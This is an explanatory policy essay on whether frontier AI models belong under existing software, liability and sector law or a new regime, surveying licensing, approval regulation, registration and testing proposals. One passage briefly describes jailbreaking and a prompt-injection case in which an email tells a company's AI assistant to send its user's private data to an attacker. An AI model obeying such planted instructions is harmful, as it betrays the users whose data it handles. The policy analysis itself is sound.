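# Whether Frontier AI Models Should Be Regulated Under Existing Software Law or as a New Category

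## What the choice is, and how general-purpose models differ from earlier software

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the developer didn't train it for one particular task, so people can adapt it to many uses. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Any such list quickly becomes outdated because each major release moves the frontier.

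Governments have to decide whether existing law is enough for frontier AI models or whether the models need a separate regime. Existing law means the statutes, liability rules and agency powers already in force when a technology arrives. Many of these laws already apply to software. Fraud is a crime whether or not it involves a computer, lenders may not discriminate by hand or by algorithm, and medical devices that run on software are still regulated as medical devices. A separate regime means rules written for one technology, with their own definition and duties and usually their own regulator.

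Opinion divides roughly three ways. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends existing law, arguing that a well-designed legal system rarely needs to change in response to new technology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls frontier models "a distinct regulatory challenge" because they could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would leave most software under existing law and put new duties on the few large companies that build the most powerful systems.

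### Four choices that a government can make separately

Deciding whether to regulate frontier AI models as a new category involves four choices. A government can pass a new statute or rely on its existing powers. It can create a new regulator or give the work to an existing agency. It can write a new trigger (the fact that brings a product, firm or activity under a rule) or keep the old ones. It can require premarket review, an official check that a firm must complete before it sells or releases a product, or step in only afterwards.

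Real measures combine these in almost every way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks AI-enabled medical devices before sale, but does so under the law it already had for devices. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites an FDA count of more than 800 approved by May 2024. The Take It Down Act is a new federal statute that makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. As Sexton points out, it punishes the person who spreads the images and puts no technical restrictions on the tool that made them.

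California's SB 53 goes further. It is a new statute with a new trigger, the amount of computation a developer used in training. It requires incident reports and published risk assessments, but a company does not need permission to release a model. Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would add a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the three differ on how models would be reviewed. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government stop dangerous models, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

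| Measure | New statute | New regulator | New trigger | Review before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA checks on AI medical devices | No | No | No | Yes |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No | Yes | Voluntary on paper |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row needs explanation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, created a class of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order relies on existing agencies and states that its section on frontier models does not authorize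 a mandatory licence.

Practice seems to have moved away from that text. Officials finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI, wrote that the administration was regularly blocking releases based on criteria it had not specified. By October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, was using the word "licensing" with little hedging, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Outsiders cannot check the criteria while the framework stays secret. Still, if these accounts are right, the United States acquired something close to premarket review of frontier models without a new statute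 or agency.

The four choices constrain one another somewhat. The main link, at least in American law, is that an agency's regulations generally need a statute authorizing them, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. An agency can write a more detailed definition than a legislature can and revise it faster, but a court can strike it down on grounds that do not apply to an act of Congress. Many regimes put a broad definition in the statute and have an agency maintain a technical one.

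### Conventional programs, task-specific systems and general-purpose models

Whether frontier models fit existing software rules depends partly on how they differ from the software legislators wrote them for. "Software" covers at least three quite different things.

In a conventional program, such as one for payroll, a programmer writes out the steps. The program multiplies the hours worked by the hourly rate and pays any hours above forty at one and a half times that rate. If a worker gets the wrong amount, somebody can look for the line that caused the error and fix it. Large programs have bugs that nobody finds for years, but everything they do follows from written instructions.

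A task-specific system is a machine-learning system built for one defined task, such as scoring loan applications. Nobody writes the scoring rule by hand. Instead, the developer collects past applications, with figures such as income and existing debt, and records whether each borrower repaid. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible, a method called supervised learning. The developer also holds back some past applications and tests the finished system by comparing its predictions for them with the actual outcomes.

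*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why that last step is important to regulators. The test has a clear target because everyone knows what the system is for, and a limited scope because the system will only process loan applications. A second evaluator with the same data can repeat it. Evaluators can use the same method to check whether the system treats some groups of applicants worse than others. The developer usually knows who will use the system and for what, and often builds it with the lender, so both can foresee most of the ways it might do harm.

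A general-purpose model starts with a different kind of training. The developer gathers an immense amount of text, hides words in it, and has the model predict them. Researchers call this method self-supervision because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. To predict missing words in any sort of text, the model must build an internal representation of how language fits together. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to a grasp of meaning. For their purpose, it matters that the representation lets the model do many jobs for which nobody trained it.

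This first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further either on a narrower body of data or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify. Finally, the user writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language that doesn't change the model's internal numbers. A bank can ask a general-purpose model to assess a loan application, and a publisher can ask the same model for a bedtime story, without either having to build anything.

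A lender that wanted its loan-scoring system to do a different job would usually have to build a new system. Another company can fine-tune a general-purpose model for a new job without knowing how the original developer built it, and the developer may not know about the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues still count the fine-tuned model as general-purpose, even if the company uses it only to score loans, because it retains the original model's broad representation.

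The model is also only one part of what people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Developers can add further software, known as scaffolding, that lets a model make plans and operate other programs, and they call the result an agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that capability increasingly comes from this scaffolding and from the computing power available while the system runs, as well as from the model. An official who tests only the model may therefore learn little about an agent that somebody builds on it six months later.

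Testing is also harder because nobody can hold back a sample of "everything people might ask" and score the model against it. Evaluators instead use sets of questions meant to measure general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues judge the connection between those scores and performance on actual jobs to be often quite tenuous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evaluation gap" and adds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

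Bills that ignore these differences can impose requirements that don't suit general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues give the example of New Mexico's House Bill 60, whose definition of AI includes systems that generate content. The bill requires disclosure of who owns the datasets and which "factors in the data" produced an output. A lender could answer that about a loan-scoring system, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer truthfully about a model trained on a large part of the internet.

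It is not always clear which models count as general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to various tasks. A legislator thinking of chatbots might well not intend to include it.

People draw opposite conclusions from these facts about which law should apply. Those who want a separate regime argue that nobody can list a frontier model's abilities in advance, so rules written for known uses will miss some of the dangers. Wang and colleagues argue that the model is a poor thing to regulate, because a loan assessment and a bedtime story raise different worries and share little except technical properties of the model, such as its size. They would aim the rules at uses and their consequences, and allow technology-specific rules only under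 narrow conditions.

### Triggers, regulated units and technology-neutral rules

Those two camps disagree partly about the regulated unit, the thing a rule applies to. It can be a model, a use such as lending, a product such as a medical device, or a company. Lawyers call regulation entity-based when its duties fall on a company as a whole rather than on each model or use. The trigger for regulation is separate from the duties that follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for instance, that a company's total yearly spending on AI research could bring it under the law. The duties could then cover how it guards its secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff, neither of which is a property of any model.

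Whatever triggers the law, companies have to be able to tell whether it applies to them. LawAI warns that a vague definition will lead some firms to do more than the law requires, out of caution, and others to break it unintentionally.

Arguments over crops produced the distinction that later debates rely on most, between product-based and process-based triggers for regulation. A product-based trigger depends on what a product is or does. Canadian officials, for example, review a plant with a novel trait whether its breeder used genetic engineering or ordinary crossing. A process-based trigger depends on the technique used. European Union legislation on genetically modified organisms targets crops altered with recombinant DNA, and Wang and colleagues report that seed producers responded by turning to chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random.

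A technology-neutral rule governs an activity or its consequences without singling out any technology. For example, a legal limit on pesticide residue in wheat applies to all wheat, however it was bred. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the usual argument for such rules, which is that legislators need not rewrite them for each new invention. It also suggests pairing them with guidelines that a regulator can amend more easily. However, a broad principle can leave a company unsure what it must do in a particular case.

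AI law has examples of each. The American "covered frontier model" has a product-based trigger because it depends on what a model can do, while a compute threshold depends on how the developer trained the model. The law against lending discrimination is neutral and applies in the same way whether a bank uses a frontier model or a clerk.

### Why crops, foods and biologics are useful comparisons

Officials faced a version of this choice with genetically modified crops, novel foods and biologics, when they had to decide whether each was different enough to need its own law. A modified soybean looks like any other soybean but comes from a new technique. A novel food may be common elsewhere but have no history of being eaten locally. Biologics are medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, that manufacturers derive from living organisms and that are harder to characterize than chemically synthesized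 drugs. The United States regulated modified crops under existing statutes, the European Union wrote new ones, and biologics got their own licensing system. Those decisions are decades old, so their consequences are clearer than those of AI law, most of which is only a few years old.

The comparison has a limit that applies to all three. A food or a drug has a known use. People eat the food, and trials test the drug for the disease and at the dose its maker names. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for something else, but the reviewer has still had a specific claim to examine. In this respect a loan-scoring system is more like a drug than like a frontier model. The developer of a general-purpose model names no single use and cannot foresee many of the uses customers will find, so an official who reviews one before release must first decide what to test it for.

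## The case for applying existing law

The core of the case for existing law is that officials who can't tell what to test a general-purpose model for could regulate how people use it rather than the model itself. A bank that used a frontier model to judge loan applications would answer to banking regulators, and a hospital that used the same model to read scans would answer to health regulators, as each does now for its other software.

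### The law of the horse

Lawyers had this argument earlier about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (1996) questioned whether the subject existed. He recalled that Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the university's law school, was proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many lawsuits involve horses, including disputes over sales, races and kicks. But a student who read every case about kicks, he argued, would still know little about the law of injuries, and would do better to learn the general rules and then apply them to horses. He recommended the same approach for networks: "Develop a sound law of intellectual property, then apply it to computer networks."

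His first reason was that lawyers predict technology badly. He expected his own knowledge of cyberspace to be out of date in five years, "if not five months". His second was that the law hadn't caught up with older machines. Courts still disagreed about when a researcher could photocopy a journal article, and the Supreme Court had once split four to four on the question. If judges and legislators couldn't settle the rules for photocopying, he saw little chance that they would write good special rules for something that changed much faster. His advice was to do "by and large, nothing", and after that to "keep doing what you have been doing".

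Easterbrook supported some new law, though people who cite the talk sometimes leave this out. He wanted legislators to clarify any right that networks had made unclear, and to create property rights where none existed. His example was internet domain names, which pranksters were registering in the names of presidential candidates. He resisted changing the substance of the law just because a machine had made something cheaper. In his view, cheap copying might call for more prosecutors, but not for a new definition of infringement.

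In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), Lawrence Lessig replied to Easterbrook that lawyers could learn something general from cyberspace, but only by working through particular cases. Law, social norms, prices and the physical or technical design of a place all limit what people do. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a law against selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop. The owner of a website in the 1990s couldn't see who was visiting, so the same law protected children less online.

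Lessig's reply suggests a way to test the case for applying existing law to AI, which is to check whether a rule depends on a fact that the new technology removes. Laws against impersonation, for example, may have worked partly because imitating a stranger's voice used to be hard. If a rule depended on such a fact, applying it unchanged gives people less protection than before. Easterbrook's advice still looks sound for other rules.

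### Four arguments against a special regime

Defenders of existing law argue that a model injures people only when somebody puts it to use, and that the agency overseeing that use already knows what can go wrong. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected in *Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything* (2023) that the people racing to regulate AI software separately were overlooking how much regulation already covered it. Arkoudas gives examples in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees the software that controls reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the software that flies aircraft, and the FDA the software in medical devices. The aviation guidelines are specific enough that European and Canadian authorities use them too. Arkoudas thinks a single set of rules for the risks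 of AI makes no more sense than a single set for the risks of software.

Coleman (2024), writing for the Paragon Institute, makes the same case for health care, arguing that broad AI rules lump very different technologies together and ignore existing patient safeguards. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that regulators were dealing with machine learning in hiring, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. It cites Corrigan and Daniels (2024) among those who would rather adapt existing laws than start over.

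This argument works best when the harm passes through a regulated industry, which is not always the case. *Systemic Regulation of AI* (2024), which argues for regulating AI as a technology, opens with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which someone asked for help acquiring live 1918 influenza virus to release it. Releasing the virus would be a crime, but no sector agency supervises how an individual uses a chatbot in the way that agencies supervise banks and hospitals.

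Supporters also argue that most of the conduct people fear from AI is already unlawful. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, recommends that governments apply the technology-neutral statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they collect evidence. Negligence law is also technology-neutral. A company that fails to take reasonable care and injures someone owes that person damages, whether it left a bolt loose or released an untested model.

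American courts have already applied existing rules to the misuse of AI. Several lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, notes that judges punished them under the ordinary standards of professional conduct, which required no new law. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* criticizes an early version of a Texas AI bill. The bill would have required distributors of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, although laws against discrimination in finance, housing and education already bound the companies concerned. It would also have created a council with power to issue binding rules on "ethical AI". Two overlapping duties cost more to comply with than one, and a company can't be sure that courts will interpret them the same way. A duplicate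 duty can still be worth having if it forces a company to keep records, because a rejected applicant can rarely find out that a model discriminated.

Another argument for relying on existing law is that rules written for a new technology can become outdated. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate, and finds it in the history of novels, comic books, radio and video games. Legislators therefore write rules when they know least about the subject, "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Bad rules are then hard to remove. Dickinson uses the term "ossification" for agencies leaving outdated regulations in place because the procedure for changing them has become too burdensome. Negligence law ages better because judges decide afresh in each case what reasonable care requires.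 The International Center for Law & Economics adds that waiting has an "option value" because a government can still regulate next year with better evidence, but it can't undo the costs that a premature rule has already imposed.

Old law also goes out of date, and the best examples come from the same think tank. FAA rules on certifying pilots assume that a human is flying, and federal standards for vehicle controls assume that one is driving. These rules predate modern AI and fit it badly because they specify how a job gets done. The argument about age therefore favours general rules over specific ones, but not necessarily old rules over new ones.

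The last argument is that the largest technology companies would probably shape a special regime meant to restrain them. Dickinson draws on public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats legislators and officials as people with their own interests. A few large companies would gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they would pay lobbyists to get one. The cost would be spread across millions of customers and firms that don't exist yet, none of whom have much reason to fight the rule. On this theory, a startup would then struggle to afford the paperwork. Easterbrook had the same worry, and cited as an example the special provision for agricultural fairs in American copyright law.

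This seems a good reason to distrust a licensing system that covers every developer. It is a weaker objection to rules that cover only the few companies at the frontier, since a startup would fall outside them. Large companies can also capture an existing agency, which deals with the same firms year after year.

### What "normal technology" asks for

The best-known recent work on this side is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They argue that people should treat AI as a tool that they can and should stay in control of, and that doing so won't require "drastic policy interventions". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

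Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use those methods, and adopting the products, and they see limits on the speed of each stage. A hospital, for example, can't reorganize itself around a new model the week it comes out. They also warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They instead recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan gave policymakers the advice "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in slides for a World Bank conference.

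Slow adoption offers little reassurance about criminals, who don't need to reorganize an institution such as a hospital before they can use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling it. They say their case on misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what governments do to strengthen the defenders.

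Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, and bypasses the legislature. They don't rule such measures out, but the more extraordinary the measure, the stronger the justification they want. Controlling nuclear weapons has been enormously costly, and it worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the techniques are widely known and freely downloadable models trail the best ones by months. If restrictions gain only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into defences that work wherever the attack comes from: screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to report security flaws, and helping schools and power grids test their own systems. They point out that automated tools for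 finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that defenders adopted those tools without any government restricting them.

They also expect restrictions to grow, because a government determined to keep capable models out of circulation would have to license releases and then restrict downloadable models. They wrote this a few weeks before the White House order of June, and later accounts of unofficial licensing suggest the worry was reasonable.

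People who favor applying existing law can still want to change it. Kapoor and Narayanan see transparency and auditing requirements and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who think AI is an abnormal technology, and they regret that Congress has enacted none of these measures. They rank voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale of how extraordinary a measure is.

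Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more explicit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November to launch the research organization STABL. They call advanced AI "transformative" and say that institutions "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". They reject two positions. The first is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view they find among AI executives and, to their surprise, some of the industry's harshest critics. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and expects the technology to fit around them. They think this second attitude explains bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

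Kapoor and colleagues are far from defending the status quo, as their example from medicine shows. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, partly because of regulation, so they ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers. They still expect organizations to change more slowly than the technology, as the 2025 essay did, and that essay had already allowed for transformative technologies. But they now say openly that some of the institutions people rely on to handle AI need rebuilding first, so it would be wrong to cite them in support of the claim that existing law is enough.

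### Enforcing the law and loosening it

Some people who favor applying existing law want officials to enforce it against AI companies, while others mainly want less regulation. The two groups make similar arguments against a licensing bill but soon disagree. Willems (2026), in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, observes that existing law isn't necessarily more lenient than a new statute. Congress could pass an AI statute that shields developers from lawsuits over what their customers do, much as Section 230 limits websites' liability for what users post. Someone who trusts courts to discipline AI companies should oppose such a shield, while someone who wants less regulation might welcome it.

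The Cato Institute's pieces from the autumn of 2026 lean towards less regulation. Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, is suspicious of any issue on which everyone suddenly becomes populist and passionate. Cato's policy writing is nonetheless open to a federal law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, discusses Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI and says that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, provided that it replaces the patchwork of state laws with a single set of rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues after the November elections that there is room for a light-touch law because the new Congress wants heavy regulation and the president can veto it.

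States are creating a patchwork of AI laws. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. These laws complicate the argument for relying on existing law, because by late 2026 existing law in California includes SB 53, a statute about frontier models. A federal law that preempted such statutes might be wise, but it would be a new law on AI. The International Center for Law & Economics supports both applying existing law and changing it, since it wants the fraud and discrimination statutes applied and the rules that assume a human pilot or driver removed.

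Support for enforcement funding is a rough way to distinguish people who want existing law applied to frontier AI from people who want less regulation. To enforce existing law against AI systems, agencies need investigators who understand those systems. Someone who opposes both a new regime and the budget to enforce the existing one wants less regulation, even if they argue for applying existing law.

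### Law that acts after the harm

The main objection to relying on existing law is that most of it applies only after harm has occurred. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish preventing harm from responding to it, and fraud, discrimination and negligence law mostly respond. Some sector rules, such as the FDA's device reviews, apply earlier, but a general-purpose model can reach the public without going through any of them. A court can order compensation for a biased loan decision, but compensation would not be an adequate remedy for an epidemic.

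Supporters of existing law argue that liability prevents accidents because developers want to avoid paying for them. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident. The safeguard avoids an expected loss of $5 million, so a developer that expects to pay for the accident will buy it without being ordered to. Nor does a regulator need to know which safeguard is best, which matters in a field where developers usually know more than regulators. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) describes how judges and juries are defining responsible use of AI case by case, and companies that were never sued can change their practices after reading about a competitor's defeat.

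This calculation holds only if the developer would actually have to pay. Courts may not trace harm back to the developer if another company fine-tuned the model and a user misused it. If they traced it back in only one case in ten, the developer's expected cost would fall from $5 million to $500,000, and it would skip the $1 million safeguard. A company also can't lose more than it has. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, society would gain by spending up to $2 billion to remove that risk. But a developer with $10 billion in assets would have an expected loss of only $100 million, so the threat of a lawsuit would justify spending no more than that. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers already underinvest in safety because they are unlikely to bear the full cost their systems impose on others.

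Liability therefore works well for harms that are fairly common, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. It is not enough for rare and enormous harms, and the supporters of existing law who take those most seriously don't rely on it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience measures act before the harm and don't require developers to get permission. For example, a laboratory that screens its DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether the buyer learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. But somebody has to legislate for those measures, fund them and coordinate the agencies involved. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this, and that restricting a few companies is much easier.

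## The case for a separate regime

People who want a separate regime argue that only the company that builds a frontier model can deal with some of its dangers. Anderljung and colleagues made the first full case for this in 2023. Their proposals cover any model that could seriously endanger public safety, because many of the rules would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous. The proposals leave out narrow systems, such as one built to find poisonous molecules. The builder of such a system usually knows what it is for, and so is easier to hold liable under ordinary law.

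### Why rules about use may miss the danger

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. As a developer adds data and computing power, a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, but acknowledge that researchers dispute the effect. Users also discover abilities after release. They found, for instance, that a model solves more problems if the prompt tells it to reason step by step.

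Rules about known uses do little about an ability that nobody expected, especially when it is used by a criminal whom no agency supervises. The dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly probably matters less than it seems to, since an ability that grew gradually can still surprise people who never tested for it.

Models are also hard to control once they are in use. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wording that gets around the refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking. Attackers can also hide instructions in text that a model will read. For example, an email could contain an instruction for a company's AI assistant to send the attacker its user's private data. The company would have done nothing unlawful, and it would be unable to repair the model.

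In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a pitch to Andy Burnham, now Britain's prime minister, Ritchie argues that regulating the models themselves is more practical than regulating only their use. If the government wants models to resist jailbreaking, it can ask the few companies that build them, or it can ask thousands of businesses that use them but have neither the expertise nor the access to do it. Ritchie would also keep the rules about use, just as Britain regulates both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts.

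Anderljung and colleagues also note that whether a model's work is harmful often depends on circumstances its developer can't see. A model that writes a company newsletter can write propaganda equally well, and the developer may be unable to tell which it is doing. This difficulty seems to help the case against a separate regime, because rules about use are better suited to it.

The remaining argument is that models spread quickly. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less. In February of that year Meta let approved researchers download its model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several public websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT, though the imitation fell short of the original. Regulators of banks or hospitals cannot recall a model once strangers have copied it. Anderljung and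 colleagues therefore want rules that apply before release. They also want rules during development, because thieves can steal an unreleased model.

A rule on the developer can prevent theft and careless publication of a model, but it can't stop a rival, perhaps in another country, from building one as good. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on that kind of catching up when they say that restrictions gain only a few months. A few months could still be valuable if people spent them repairing vulnerable software, so the case for restricting a model depends partly on the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, which Anderljung and colleagues also welcome.

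### What approval regulation needs in order to work

Anderljung and colleagues want safety standards, reporting to the government and some means of enforcement. The strictest measure they consider is requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. American law already has rules similar to a development licence. People need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who handle the most dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of the day might be excessive. They would reserve it for activities that evidence suggests could do large-scale harm and that other rules can't handle.

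Licensing proposals often call for "an FDA for AI", a form of approval regulation. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, defines approval regulation in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as a combination of two powers. The regulator requires a firm to experiment on a new product before selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. A licence that anyone can get by paying a fee doesn't qualify, and neither do compulsory tests that can't stop a sale.

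The combination leads firms to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves. A drug company also has a reason to be honest with the regulator about its current product, because it expects most of its profit to come from new ones.

Carpenter then lists the conditions that make this possible for drugs, and finds that frontier models fit them badly.

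A regulator needs an identifiable product. For a drug, this is the molecule, and thousands of patients take the same one, so statisticians can pool their results. It isn't clear which altered versions of an AI model count as new products. Low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that needs little compute, lets many people make their own versions, and models may eventually build other models. If the law counts every version, inspectors will be spread too thin and miss a dangerous one, but a dangerous one may also escape review if the law counts only a few.

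Carpenter considers the reply that AI testing resembles a bank stress test, in which examiners try to make one thing fail and don't need a large sample. But he knows of no financial regulator that makes a firm pass a stress test before releasing a product. He suggests first agreeing on a standard evaluation for a set of basic models, then working out how to adapt it to their variants.

The regulator also needs to know which firms make the product and where. A drug has a sponsor, a company that submits the application and answers for the product afterwards. The developers of the leading AI models are well known, but far more organizations adapt and deploy those models, and they can add risks of their own. Doctors and courts police the use of a drug after approval, but AI has no equivalent of the prescribing doctor. Carpenter thinks the high cost of training might solve part of the problem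 by leaving only a few developers. Sexton's short list of frontier developers suggests that this condition is currently the easiest to meet, at least for the original models.

The condition about harms is much harder to meet. Drug reviewers can list most of what might go wrong and estimate how likely it is. They know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to measure the damage. Carpenter illustrates what AI lacks with a simple model from insurance, which treats the total harm over a period as the sum of the costs of the separate accidents:

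*X* = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of accidents and each *Y* is the cost of one. If accidents happen twice a year and cost $10 million each, on average, the expected harm is $20 million a year. An insurer needs to know both how often accidents happen and how much they cost. For frontier models, the costs are especially hard to estimate, because estimating them requires some idea of what could go wrong.

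Carpenter distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. Under deep ambiguity, they can't complete the list either. Past accidents may not help much, since worse ones may be possible. He proposes "speculative pathology", in which experts, perhaps helped by AI, imagine failures in detail, much as military academies play war games. He warns that an imagined catastrophe shouldn't by itself justify the most restrictive rule. That seems right, but it leaves the regulator without an obvious threshold for refusing a release.

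The remaining conditions concern what officials can observe. A laboratory could train a model without announcing it, whereas a drug company would struggle to develop and sell a new medicine in secret. Regulators might detect large training runs from the computing power and electricity they use. Officials must also be able to tell whether firms ran the tests they promised, which is difficult even with drugs. Carpenter cites a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Unlike most abandoned drugs, a model that a company has decided not to release is still worth stealing.

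Despite all this, Carpenter thinks it would be premature to give up on approval regulation. The system for drugs took most of a century to develop, and he would consider starting with something lighter for AI, such as registration, and learning from it. *Certified Safe*, which cites *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter's later work with Ezell, is more supportive of approval regulation, but it lists several measures that governments should seriously pursue before applying such regulation to frontier models.

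### Four proposals and who would enforce them

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) makes the lightest proposal. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments can't regulate what they can't see. Before ChatGPT, governments could see AI well enough because it was part of a bank's lending system or a company's medical device. They can't see general-purpose models in the same way. A safety agency can buy a car and crash it, but a frontier developer's training methods are trade secrets, and university researchers can't afford to rebuild the largest models.

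Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model is, what data they trained it on, which tests they ran and what they know about its abilities and risks. They wouldn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard. When she first proposed this with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, they suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because the government had no knowledge of models beyond that size, and they didn't claim that such models would be dangerous. This makes registration attractive to people who disagree about the risks, since it could produce the evidence to settle the disagreement.

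Business customers would help enforce registration. A company buying access to a model would have to check that the model is registered or face a penalty, just as an employer must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. The government could therefore halt most commercial use of a model quickly by suspending its registration, a power Hadfield calls an off-switch. Suspension would work much less well against someone who has downloaded the model and ignores the law. The power to suspend also makes registration less modest than it looks, because officials who can suspend a model without having published any standard would have some of the same discretion that people now criticize in the White House's secret testing framework.

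Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would go further and test the models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he proposes a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would pay most of the new body's costs, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

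A model would come under review if it scored above set thresholds on the body's benchmarks, a product-based trigger. At first, developers would voluntarily share such a model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test its abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and would look for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, foreign or American, open or closed, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The scheme would then be very close to approval regulation, although the body would do much of the testing that the FDA leaves to drug companies. Hassabis also mentions that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

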